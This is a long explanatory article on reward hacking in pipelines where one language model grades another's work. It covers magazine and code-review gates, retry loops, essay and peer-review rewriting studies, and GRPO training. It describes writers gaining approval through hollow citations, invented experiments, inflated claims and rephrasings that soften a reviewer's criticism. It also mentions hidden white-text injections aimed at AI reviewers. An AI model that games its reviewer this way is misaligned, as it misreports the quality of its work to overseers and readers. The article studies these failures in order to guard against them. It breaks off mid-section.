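# Reward hacking when one language model reviews another's work

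## What is a review gate, and what counts as gaming it?

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to instructions. Reward hacking can happen wherever one LLM grades another's work and software acts on the grade. The work may be an article, a code change, a contract or a scientific paper. It may also be a model's practice answers during training, in which case the grade shapes what that model learns.

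The model that produces the work is the writer, and the model that grades it is the reviewer. The review gate is the rule that turns the reviewer's verdict into an action: publish, merge, revise or discard. Researchers also call the writer a generator or policy, and the reviewer a judge, grader, evaluator or verifier, partly because separate fields grew up around the same task. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares research on evaluation metrics, which measure finished systems, with research on reward models, which score outputs during training. Both fields build programs that score text, yet fewer than a tenth of the citations crossed from one field to the other.

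### One article, start to finish

Suppose an online magazine wants an explainer on whether heat pumps work in cold climates. The writer receives the question and five source documents and drafts 900 words. The reviewer receives the draft and a rubric with four criteria: the opening must answer the question, every figure must have a source, nothing may contradict the documents, and a lay reader must be able to follow the text. Each criterion is worth five points, and the draft needs 16 out of 20 to pass.

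The first draft scores 13, and the reviewer comments that three figures lack sources and the opening is vague. The gate's rule is "revise" for any score below 16, so the software sends the draft back with the comments. The next version scores 17, and the magazine's site publishes it without an editor reading it. This cycle of rejection, feedback and resubmission is called a retry loop.

Real products work this way. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) describes the basic pattern, in which one LLM call generates a response and another evaluates it and returns feedback. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide to the company's agent platform, the software automatically sets up a grader with a separate context window (the text a model has in view), so that the writer's choices do not sway it. The grader reports which criteria passed or failed, and the writer uses that report in its next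 attempt. The worked example in Nowicki and Bhat's *Outcomes* (2026) is close to the magazine's case. A writer drafts a research brief with citations, a grader fetches every web address and checks every quotation, and the writer revises the brief until it passes.

The fetching matters. Consider what the writer could have done about its three unsourced figures. It could have found them in the documents and cited the right pages. It could also have attached to each one the name of a document that discusses heat pumps and does not contain the figure. A reviewer that only looks for a citation next to each number will give both versions the same 17 points. The hollow citations are gaming: they raise the score, or the pass rate, by a route that does not improve the work. (Gaming and reward hacking are synonyms here.)

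Nobody can tell the two versions apart by score alone. That requires ground truth, a measure of real quality that does not depend on the reviewer, such as a known answer, a test result or an expert's judgment. For the heat pump article, it means opening the documents. The magazine can then also work out the reviewer's false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The magazine could give part of the checking to a fixed rule, ordinary code that returns the same result every time, however persuasive the wording. Code can easily test whether a cited figure appears in the cited document. The magazine could also add an adversarial reviewer, a second model told to find what is wrong with the draft or with the first reviewer's verdict.

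### Why the score and the quality come apart

The magazine wants accurate and useful articles but has no easy way to measure those qualities, so it uses the score an LLM gives after reading a rubric. That score is often a decent proxy. Gehrmann asked several LLMs whether summaries were attributable to their source articles, over 7,793 examples, and the models matched human annotators in roughly 70 to 74% of cases. Human annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the models were not obviously worse than a second person. But two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, which Gehrmann reads as a sign that they rely on similar features in the text. A writer that learns to produce those features may get higher scores from more than one reviewer.

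A gap between score and quality does limited harm until someone starts selecting work by its score. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Its scores served as ground truth and as training labels for smaller proxy models. They then optimized a writer model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest (best-of-*n*). The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root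 of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

Random error in the reviewer cannot easily explain why quality falls instead of merely lagging behind the score. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A draft that scores x points above average is then expected to be better than average by x multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a draft that scores ten points above average is really about five points better. The rest is lucky error, but picking the higher score still helps. Gao and colleagues derived this and noted that such noise can never make quality fall as the score rises, so their falling gold scores needed another cause. One possible cause is a reviewer that rewards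 something that lowers quality, or that was rare in the work its makers tested it on; hollow citations fit both descriptions.

How far one can safely optimise against the stand-in depends on how accurate it is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons as training data. The achievable improvement grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no improvement and risks making things worse. Doubling the ceiling that the data impose means raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. These results are about trained reward models, and they do not show how many revisions the magazine can safely make against its rubric.

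Even a careful team can't guarantee that its proxy, the measure standing in for the true reward, is impossible to exploit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof that, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. Plenty of proxies may still hold up under the modest optimization pressure they actually meet.

### Where the pressure comes from

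Retry loops can put more pressure on a reviewer than they appear to. Suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts a bad draft one time in ten, and the writer submits five equally bad drafts. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real errors are rarely independent, since a reviewer that catches a fault once will often catch it again, and this lowers the figure. Feedback raises it. By the formula in Gao and colleagues' paper, keeping the best of five drafts written without feedback moves the writer by only about 0.8 units of divergence, against about 6 for the best of a thousand, but the magazine's writer also has a list of the features that lost it points.

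Prompt optimisation software automatically rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The magazine's engineers might use it to try fifty versions of the writer's instructions on old commissions. If one version includes the line "attach a source to every figure", and this leads to hollow citations that the reviewer accepts, that version may well win, and every later article will be written under the same instruction. Engineers usually guard against flukes with a held-out set, test cases that they keep away from the writer, the reviewer and the optimiser. This will not help much if the same reviewer grades the held-out articles, because it will accept hollow citations there too.

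Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that received high rewards. When the rewards are a reviewer's scores, training can build a habit of gaming the reviewer into the model's weights, and that habit can persist after the reviewer is removed.

None of this requires an intent to deceive, or even awareness that a reviewer exists. Only drafts that pass are kept, so the kept drafts share whatever made them pass. Gehrmann recalls that researchers once trained systems against word-overlap metrics, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer. Those systems had no plan to game the metric, but they learned to produce disfluent text that scored very well.

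The resulting damage, which we can call exposure, is how often the writer produces a worthless pattern multiplied by how often the reviewer accepts it. For example, a reviewer might accept half of all articles with hollow citations. If the writer produces them in 2% of its drafts, exposure is 1%. If optimisation raises that 2% to 40%, exposure rises to 20%, even though the reviewer has not changed. An engineer who tests the reviewer on the same examples before and after optimisation will get the same result.

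### Who is gaming what

A reviewer can game the way it is scored, just as a writer can game the reviewer. Reviewers are models too, and people need some measure of a good verdict to tune and train them. Suppose the magazine scores its reviewer by agreement with past editors, and nine in ten of the test articles are good. A reviewer that always answers "pass" agrees with the editors on 90% of the articles, but it also passes every bad one, so its false-positive rate is 100%.

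Other measures can be gamed in other ways. GitHub, a code-hosting site, runs an LLM reviewer called Copilot code review. Since the August update described in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a developer who closes one of the reviewer's comments can mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", and GitHub collects the answers to improve the product. The answers are sensible feedback, but if someone trained a reviewer to maximise the share marked "Addressed", it could do well by raising only trivial objections that take a minute to fix.

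Researchers have produced both kinds of gaming in experiments, and they need different fixes. When a writer has found a blind spot in the reviewer, a team can fix the reviewer or stop optimising against it. When the reviewer has stopped checking, the writer doesn't need to game anything, because careless work passes as easily as good work. Either problem can be revealed by a canary case, which is a planted test that no honest system can pass, such as a commission to quote from a document that does not exist. If the article passes review, the writer invented the quotation and the reviewer did not check it.

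Many failures at a gate are neither of these. A reviewer that overlooks a wrong date has made a plain error, since no pressure steered the draft towards that date. A reviewer that always gives long articles an extra point has a stable bias, which a team can measure and subtract as long as nothing selects on the score. Gaming begins once a retry loop, an optimiser or a training run selects on the score and the drafts get longer as a result.

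Hidden instructions from an outsider are a separate case, which security engineers call prompt injection. A scientist who adds a line of white text to a manuscript, telling any AI reader to recommend acceptance, is deliberately attacking the gate from outside. The distinction depends on who added the text, so the same line would be gaming if the pipeline's own writer came to add it because drafts with it passed more often.

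### Gates that already decide

LLM verdicts have gained formal authority most visibly in code review. Programmers propose changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally read and approve before anyone merges them into the shared code. The growing volume of code has strained this practice. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's March announcement of its own review tool, reports that code output per Anthropic engineer grew 200% in a year and describes review as a bottleneck.

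GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a change made on 1 September 2026 that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires before merging. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. Any new commit cancels an existing approval. Every Copilot review now also includes an "approval assessment", which doesn't count towards the required number by itself. The assessment is therefore only a reviewer's verdict, while the counted approval is part of a review gate.

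Copilot may also have written the code under review. Five days earlier, GitHub had extended full reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own cloud agent. Ten days after the approvals, GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Copilot closes its own comments once it finds that a new commit has addressed them. Since a developer can already ask the cloud agent to make the fix, Copilot can raise an objection, write the fix and decide that the fix is adequate.

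A pull request can also change the criteria for its own review. Teams write their review criteria into instruction files in the repository, and Copilot reads those files from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub explains in its documentation that this lets developers test new instructions before merging them. A team that lets Copilot approve changes would do well to exclude the instruction files from the paths it may approve.

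Anthropic followed in November with a beta of Claude Ship. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's written policy allows. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, where automated review is one part of a broader process, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that engineers later reverted fell by more than 40%. Reverts are closer to ground truth than any reviewer's score, but they don't account for unnoticed faults.

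Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page advises teams to start in an observe mode, in which the software posts decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce those decisions once they match the human reviewers'. This is a reasonable test for ordinary errors, but it takes place before the writer has anything to gain from passing the gate, and Goodhart's law concerns what happens afterwards.

An old approval setting can stop guaranteeing human review once bots are able to approve changes. If a team set "one approval required" with a colleague in mind and later switches on Copilot's approvals, the same setting can let through a change that no colleague has read. Anthropic warns in its course material that a plain count of required approvals no longer keeps author and approver separate, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the total. It recommends requiring review from the code's named owners.

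## What happens when a draft is revised until the reviewer approves it?

A writer can get bad work past a reviewer without any training, because repeated attempts alone raise the odds, as the earlier example of five bad drafts showed. How many published articles are bad also depends on the good drafts. Suppose one in five of the magazine's drafts is bad, and the reviewer passes a bad draft 10% of the time and a good draft 90% of the time.

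After one attempt, 2% of all drafts are bad ones that passed (0.2 × 0.1) and 72% are good ones that passed (0.8 × 0.9), so 2 in every 74 published articles, or 2.7%, are bad. Now suppose the software returns each rejected draft to the writer up to two times, the writer changes nothing that matters, and the reviewer judges each attempt independently. A bad draft now passes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, while a good one almost always passes, and 6.4% of published articles are bad. With ten attempts, the figure is 14%. With more attempts, it approaches 20%, the share of bad articles if the magazine published everything.

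Retrying raises the share of bad articles when some drafts stay bad through every revision. The writer may be unable to produce a good draft for some commissions, perhaps because the source documents don't contain the figures that the article needs, and those drafts keep returning to the reviewer. In the example, 69% of the drafts that fail the first round are bad, so most retries give a bad draft another chance to be approved. If the writer instead replaced each rejected draft with a fresh one that had the same four-in-five chance of being good, the share of bad articles would stay at 2.7% no matter how many attempts the software allowed.

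Real reviewers' judgments vary from one attempt to the next, but they aren't fully independent. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), LLMs reviewed each scientific paper three times with the same model and prompt, and for 36.9% of the papers at least one of the three scores differed from the others.

Feedback changes the calculated results more than luck does, and it can change them in either direction. It might help the writer fix the draft, or it might only show the writer what the reviewer tends to approve. The table illustrates both cases with invented numbers.

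| What happens between attempts | Share of published articles that are bad, after up to three attempts |
|---|---|
| The reviewer always repeats its first verdict | 2.7% |
| The reviewer judges afresh and nothing improves | 6.4% |
| Feedback turns half of the rejected bad drafts into good ones each time | 3.5% |
| Feedback only makes bad drafts more appealing, so their chance of passing rises from 10% to 30% to 50% | 14.6% |

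In the last two rows, the magazine ends up publishing 96% and 94% of its commissions, so an editor who looked only at the pass rate would see little difference between the two cases.

### Essays that improved mainly in the reviewer's eyes

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to compare a reviewer's scores in a revision loop with those of human readers who used the same rubric. The study started from 23 personal essays by real college applicants, and the same model reviewed and revised each one. In each round, the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, suggested changes and then made them. The loop ran for five rounds, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, both now superseded. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities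 as graders. Three of them graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the reviewer and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the reviewer scored the revisions much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the reviewer's held steady. The two sets of scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation, the least subjective criterion.

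As a control, a second copy of the reviewer graded each version without seeing any earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the humans'. So GPT-3.5 could grade these essays fairly well without that history, and its scores drifted only when it took part in the exchange.

Pan and colleagues then varied whether each role could see one previous round of the exchange or three. When writer and reviewer saw the same number of rounds, the reviewer's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Context length can't explain this, because the mismatched pairs saw more text than the pair that saw one round each. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap may still exist in the mismatched pairs.

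The researchers suspect that when the same model writes and reviews, it makes the same mistakes in both roles, so the writer drifts towards text that the reviewer overrates. This is plausible, but they never paired two different models, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of a shared conversation. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Its scores were still inflated, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

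Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, meaning gaming that develops within a conversation, with no change to the model's weights. Pan and colleagues recount that two other groups described versions of it in the same year. One had a model repeatedly revise tweets to make them more engaging. Engagement did improve, but the tweets also became more toxic, as judged by simulated readers, and the loop wasn't scoring toxicity. The other group found that a reviewer's scores inflate as a model keeps refining its own output, but it relied mostly on comparisons with reference answers, and only one of its experiments used a human judge.

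### A failing mark follows the draft

Software often keeps a record of earlier attempts, and the reviewer can easily end up seeing a line such as "attempt 2, previous score 3.1". Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this kind of information affects the reviewer's scores. They used an LLM to write one decent answer to each of 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models then scored the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the reviewer saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the second, it was also told that the answer was a revision. In the third, it was given all of this plus an attempt number and a previous score.

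The previous score was a random number below the pass mark, since drafts that pass don't come back. The answers never changed, so showing the record shouldn't have changed the scores. Over 185,271 usable evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 0.41, which cut their acceptance rates by 22 and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed. Code review was affected least, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with roughly 0.3 for the other kinds of task. The evaluations cover only 20 texts, so Kapetanovic and colleagues base their error margins on the number of texts rather than the number of evaluations.

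The size of the earlier score mattered little. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the record was present, and the drop was almost the same whether the record showed a 1.0 or a 3.9. The mere fact of an earlier failure may lower the new score, but the experiment can't confirm this because the attempt number always appeared alongside the score.

Telling the reviewer to ignore the record didn't help much. On one summarisation task, the drop was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with an explicit warning and 0.63 when GPT-4.1 had to reason through the criteria step by step. A second experiment used 441 real marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Seeing an earlier wrong label reduced the share of mistakes GPT-4.1 corrected from 22% to 11%. When the researchers planted a wrong label on messages that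 an earlier system had classified correctly, about 10% of GPT-4.1's right answers switched to the planted label. The warning helped with these messages, but Kapetanovic and colleagues don't recommend any of the prompts for general use. The direct safeguard is to leave the record out.

This looks like the reverse of the essay result, where a reviewer that could see the history became too generous. This may be because the essays had changed in line with the reviewer's suggestions, whereas the 20 answers hadn't changed at all. A reviewer may score a draft higher for following its advice, but more or less repeat a failing mark if that is all it sees. That is a guess, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

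A stricter reviewer does not always make the process safer. A good draft that fails once by chance is less likely to pass on the next try, so it goes through more rounds of revision. Each round gives the writer another chance to change a sound article to suit the reviewer's tastes.

### What rewriting does to a scientific paper's score

Scientific peer review has become the best-measured case of revising a draft to game its reviewer, partly because some conferences publish their submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. LLMs already write many of these reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection tool classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Another conference, Agents4Science, used LLMs as a review gate in 2025. Three LLMs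 reviewed each submission, and those that scored above 4.0 went on to human experts.

A single rewrite is enough to raise scores. Baumann and colleagues, who call the practice paper laundering, gave an LLM a paper's source file and its AI-written review and asked for one new version, which cost about $0.25. They did this for 60 ICLR papers, with four different instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

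Revising only the abstract can raise a paper's review score. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (January 2026), Kaneko found that paraphrased abstracts raised AI review scores across several conferences and models. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (June 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues reported a larger test on 80 rejected conference papers, half written by humans and half AI-generated. Their software usually wrote four new abstracts per round, collected six AI reviews of each and carried the highest-scoring one into the next round, for five rounds. It tried three approaches: a paraphrase with the same meaning, a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, and a version that exaggerated the paper's contribution. It left the rest of the paper, about 96% of the text, unchanged.

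Li and colleagues counted a revision as a success when the average of eight new reviews beat the average of eight old ones by a statistically significant margin. Taking the best of the three approaches for each paper, they succeeded about 38% of the time. Successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of ten from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the failures, so an author who tried this should expect a smaller gain. Some of the successes will also be luck, but three tries at a 5% significance test would produce a false success at most about 14% of the time, well below 38%. Among papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected at first, the success rate was over 50%.

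The fresh-abstract approach worked less often on longer papers. Among 20 published *Nature Communications* articles, which were about twice as long as the conference papers, it worked on four with Gemini and one with GPT.

The procedure took about five minutes and cost about $1 per conference paper. Abstracts tuned against one model or prompt also raised scores from others, though less often. An author can therefore revise and rescore an abstract with any available model before submitting it, so a conference doesn't limit the number of attempts by accepting only one version of each paper.

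*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called adversarial repackaging on more than 500 recent preprints and three reviewing models. The system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the description of the methods, but it could not change data, tables, equations or results. In each of up to eight rounds, it read the reviews, listed the recurring complaints, and chose from more than twenty ways of presenting the work differently. It kept the new version only if both the score and the tone of the comments had improved enough. The method raised the score by at least one point out of ten for 75.1% of papers, and the average gain was 1.21 points. Success rates ranged from 58% with GPT-5-mini to 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.

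The system accepted 49% of the rounds in which it had repositioned the paper against earlier research and 45% of those in which it had expanded the discussion, but only 28% of those in which it had polished sentences. One paper reported tests on only two datasets, and the reviewer model criticized this. The new version described the two datasets as "complementary data regimes". In its next review, the reviewer model listed that phrase among the paper's strengths and softened its criticism. The score rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold.

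Revision increased praise more reliably than it reduced criticism. Reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but criticism of its weaknesses softened in only 68% and became harsher in the other 32%. Criticism also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds where the total score rose. This should worry anyone who approves drafts by a single total score, as the magazine does, because a draft can make up for a serious fault that the reviewer has described by gaining points elsewhere.

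When a paper's weakness was a missing experiment, scores tended to level off at around 5.0 to 5.5, so the reviewers were still responding to substance to some extent. The claim that the scientific content stayed fixed is only partly supported. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and they judged the content preserved in only 20. Preservation scored 1.93 out of 2 for the experimental set-up but 0.97 for conclusions and main claims. In many cases, then, the rewriting kept the experiments but changed the claims about them, which is arguably a worse kind of gaming than the one the paper set out to measure.

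### Why the success rates differ so much

Hatzel and colleagues got much weaker results, and they included a control that helps interpret the others. They put 984 papers from a language-technology venue through ten rounds of review and revision, with the model Qwen 3.6 as the reviewer. When the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, so most of the 36% might have scored higher without any edits. Compared with this control, editing raised the share of papers that scored higher by about nine percentage points and reduced the share that scored lower by six.

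Hatzel and colleagues also tried telling the writer to get the paper accepted by any means, even by inventing results. This worked less well than cosmetic editing. The writer mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run, and the researchers suspect that these additions lost the paper points because they clashed with the rest of it. Fabrication may work better when the whole paper is invented, because its parts can then be consistent. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of this research, describes a project called BadScientist in which LLM reviewers gave favourable assessments to papers that had no real experiments behind them.

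One team raised three-quarters of its scores by a full point, while another barely beat chance. They used different reviewing models, scales and definitions of success, but how they chose which draft to revise seems especially important. The loop in *Review Arcade* always continued from the latest version, whether or not it had scored better, whereas the systems of Li and Yang discarded lower-scoring versions and revised the higher-scoring ones. The largest reported gains came from the experiments that selected most on the score, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

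*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* tested 4,200 versions of 120 ICLR submissions, which models had rewritten to push six rhetorical features in opposite directions. The effect on a paper's score depended on which model reviewed it, how strict that reviewer was and what the paper's original score was. No single success rate from these studies will apply to other approval steps. The main experiments also didn't use any of the strongest models of late 2026 as reviewers, so the exact figures are of little use for predicting how those models would score papers.

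### How much the writer should be told

Yang and colleagues ran several methods on the same subset of papers, which gives a rough idea of how much repeated feedback raises scores. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite after one review gained 0.33 points. A search that used only numerical scores, and changed only the abstract, gained 0.46. An agent that revised the whole paper over several rounds, without any instruction to game the reviewer, gained 0.90. The full system, which chose edits to address the reviewers' specific complaints, gained 1.53.

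These methods differ in more than one way, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the 0.90 fits the earlier point that a model can game a reviewer without intending to, though some of the gain may have been real improvement. The same concern applies beyond scientific papers. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) found that a reviewer's explanations can help a malicious contributor revise vulnerable code until it passes.

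A gate that returned only "pass" or "fail" would reveal very little to the writer, but an honest writer would then have to guess what to fix, and the magazine uses a retry loop because it wants better articles. Withholding comments protects against the last row of the table but gives up the benefit in the row above it.

A specific comment such as "The 40% figure isn't in document 3" leaves a writer fewer ways to comply than "the sourcing feels thin" does. But in the case of the two datasets, the complaint was specific and a new description still softened it. A specific comment prevents undeserved approval only if the next review checks whether the fault was fixed and doesn't accept an explanation in place of a repair.

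### When better presentation is a real improvement

Higher scores after revision can be deserved, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes, because writing is part of the work. The magazine's rubric requires that a lay reader be able to follow the article, so a draft with a clearer opening deserves its extra points. A paper that explains its method better is also, in an ordinary sense, a better paper.

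Li and colleagues had their reviewers rate soundness, contribution and presentation separately. With the new abstracts, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although nobody had changed the experiments. If the new abstracts had simply been clearer, presentation should have gained the most.

The check isn't conclusive, because a reader who finally understands an experiment may rightly decide that it is sounder than it first appeared. Li and colleagues answer that their abstracts didn't become more fluent, and that the most successful approach made them slightly less fluent. But they measured fluency by how well GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, could predict the wording, which doesn't measure how clearly an abstract explains the experiment.

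The edits themselves are better evidence. In the single-rewrite experiment, Baumann and colleagues found that the rewriter added hedging words such as "may" and "suggests", and words of emphasis such as "strong" and "robust". Its more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support, which are hard to see as clarification. Baumann and colleagues also object to the practice even when it makes papers clearer, because it makes them more alike. On a measure of textual similarity, the rewritten papers were 6.5% closer to one another than the originals.

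The text alone often doesn't show whether a revision improved the paper or gamed the reviewer. Placing a paper among earlier studies can help readers see what is new or can exaggerate it, and the sentences may look much the same either way. Yang and colleagues point out that the difference depends on whether the framing fits the underlying science. A program that examines only the wording has no well-defined target, however good it is. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether their own gains were gaming or improvement. They think the best test would be to have people review the edited papers too, but they consider this virtually impossible to arrange after the fact.

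Pan and colleagues ran a similar experiment, small and now dated, with their student essays. Human graders saw GPT-3.5's revisions improve in depth, detail and style, but the improvement either levelled off after one round or reversed in the last few. Later revisions kept the reviewer's scores high but gave human readers little or nothing more, which is relevant to how many retries a gate should allow.

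### Must a reviewer resist gaming before anyone uses it?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews of scientific papers because they fail two conditions for automating the job. The system must preserve the variety of views that several human reviewers bring, and it must not be "trivially manipulable" in ways that raise scores without improving the science.

Human reviewers are unreliable too. In an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, two committees judged the same papers, and one rejected about half of those that the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are scattered. Reviewers have different blind spots, which partly cancel out, and a trick that works on one reviewer may fail on the next. When similar models review every paper, one trick can work everywhere. Their figures give this some support, since scores from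 different AI reviewers correlated with each other at 0.49, while scores from human reviewers in the same sample correlated with each other at about 0.14. AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15, so the AI reviewers agreed with humans about as much as humans agreed with one another.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that gaming is a serious problem but rejects the demand for a reviewer that nobody can game. Hullman argues that scientific quality can't be reduced to a short, stable list of signs that a machine can detect. Any automated reviewer has to rely on such signs, and once they affect who gets published, authors will optimize for them and neglect whatever the reviewer doesn't measure, such as better theory. Hullman doesn't conclude that LLM reviewers should be banned, because submissions are already overwhelming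 human reviewers.

Hullman instead wants the makers of a review tool to state what it detects, what that is supposed to indicate, which decision it will inform, and how authors are likely to adapt. The essay separates checking that a paper is what it claims to be from judging how valuable the science is. Current systems are well suited to the first task, which includes checking that the citations exist, that nobody plagiarised the paper, and that its code reproduces its numbers. The second is harder because the signs of scientific value are open to dispute. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't remove this difficulty, since people tend to rely on the flags that software shows them, especially when they are short of time.

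The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Baumann and colleagues treat resistance to gaming as necessary but not sufficient for using AI review, although Hullman describes them as willing to use it once someone has shown that it can't be gamed. Their condition also includes the word "trivially", so it requires much less than perfect resistance. The proof mentioned earlier, that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, supports Hullman against anyone who wants a guarantee, but a conference can still ask whether its reviewer can withstand a given amount of effort to game it.

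Researchers still disagree about what a conference should do in the meantime. Baumann and colleagues would keep LLMs out of judgements that affect acceptance until the tools have passed such tests. Hullman would allow LLMs for stated purposes if the trade-offs are made public. There is little disagreement about using them to check citations, since Baumann and colleagues also think AI may be suitable for tasks whose results a person can quickly verify. The case for waiting is stronger for scores that decide whether a paper is accepted, because the LLM reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tested gave papers higher scores after one automatic rewrite that cost $0.25.

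## What does a writer learn when it is trained against an LLM reviewer?

Reinforcement learning changes the writer's weights, so gaming the reviewer carries over into its later work, whereas a writer that games the reviewer in a retry loop starts the next article with the same weights as before. Training also allows far more attempts than a retry loop does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained writers for up to 1,200 steps, with eight attempts at each prompt.

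### One step of training

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. In each step, the writer produces several answers to the same prompt, the reviewer scores each one, and the software compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The strength of this push is called the advantage:

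advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the magazine trains its writer this way, with groups of eight drafts and a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One commission calls for a figure that the source documents don't contain. In seven drafts, the writer admits this or leaves the figure out, and the reviewer fails them. In the eighth, the writer invents a figure and attaches a hollow citation, and the reviewer passes the draft. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33, so the hollow draft gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest draft gets −0.38.

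| Drafts accepted out of eight | Push on each accepted draft | Push on each rejected draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

When seven good drafts pass on an easy commission, each gets a push of only 0.38, a seventh of what the single hollow draft gets. If the reviewer had correctly failed the hollow draft along with the other seven drafts in its group, the writer would have learned nothing from that step. So when the writer can't do the work, it learns only from the reviewer's mistakes.

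Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) do so in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* because dividing biases training according to how hard each question is. Leaving it out reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Without the division, the hollow draft still gets a push of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for each accepted draft in an evenly split group and 0.125 for each good draft on the easy commission.

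A worthless pattern can start out rare and still spread. Suppose the writer uses hollow citations in one draft in a hundred on hard commissions, and the reviewer accepts half of them. About 4% of the groups of eight drafts will then contain an accepted one (1 − 0.995⁸). In a batch of 1,000 hard commissions, that is about 39 groups, and nearly all of them reinforce the pattern. The pattern becomes more common, so more groups contain it in the next step.

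### Empty openers and tidy headings

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case that Tencent researchers found by accident. The reviewer, a general-purpose model called Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the writer's answers with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no. Early in training, the writer's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and stayed that short. Many contained only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The reviewer kept accepting them, so the writer kept producing them and learned nothing useful.

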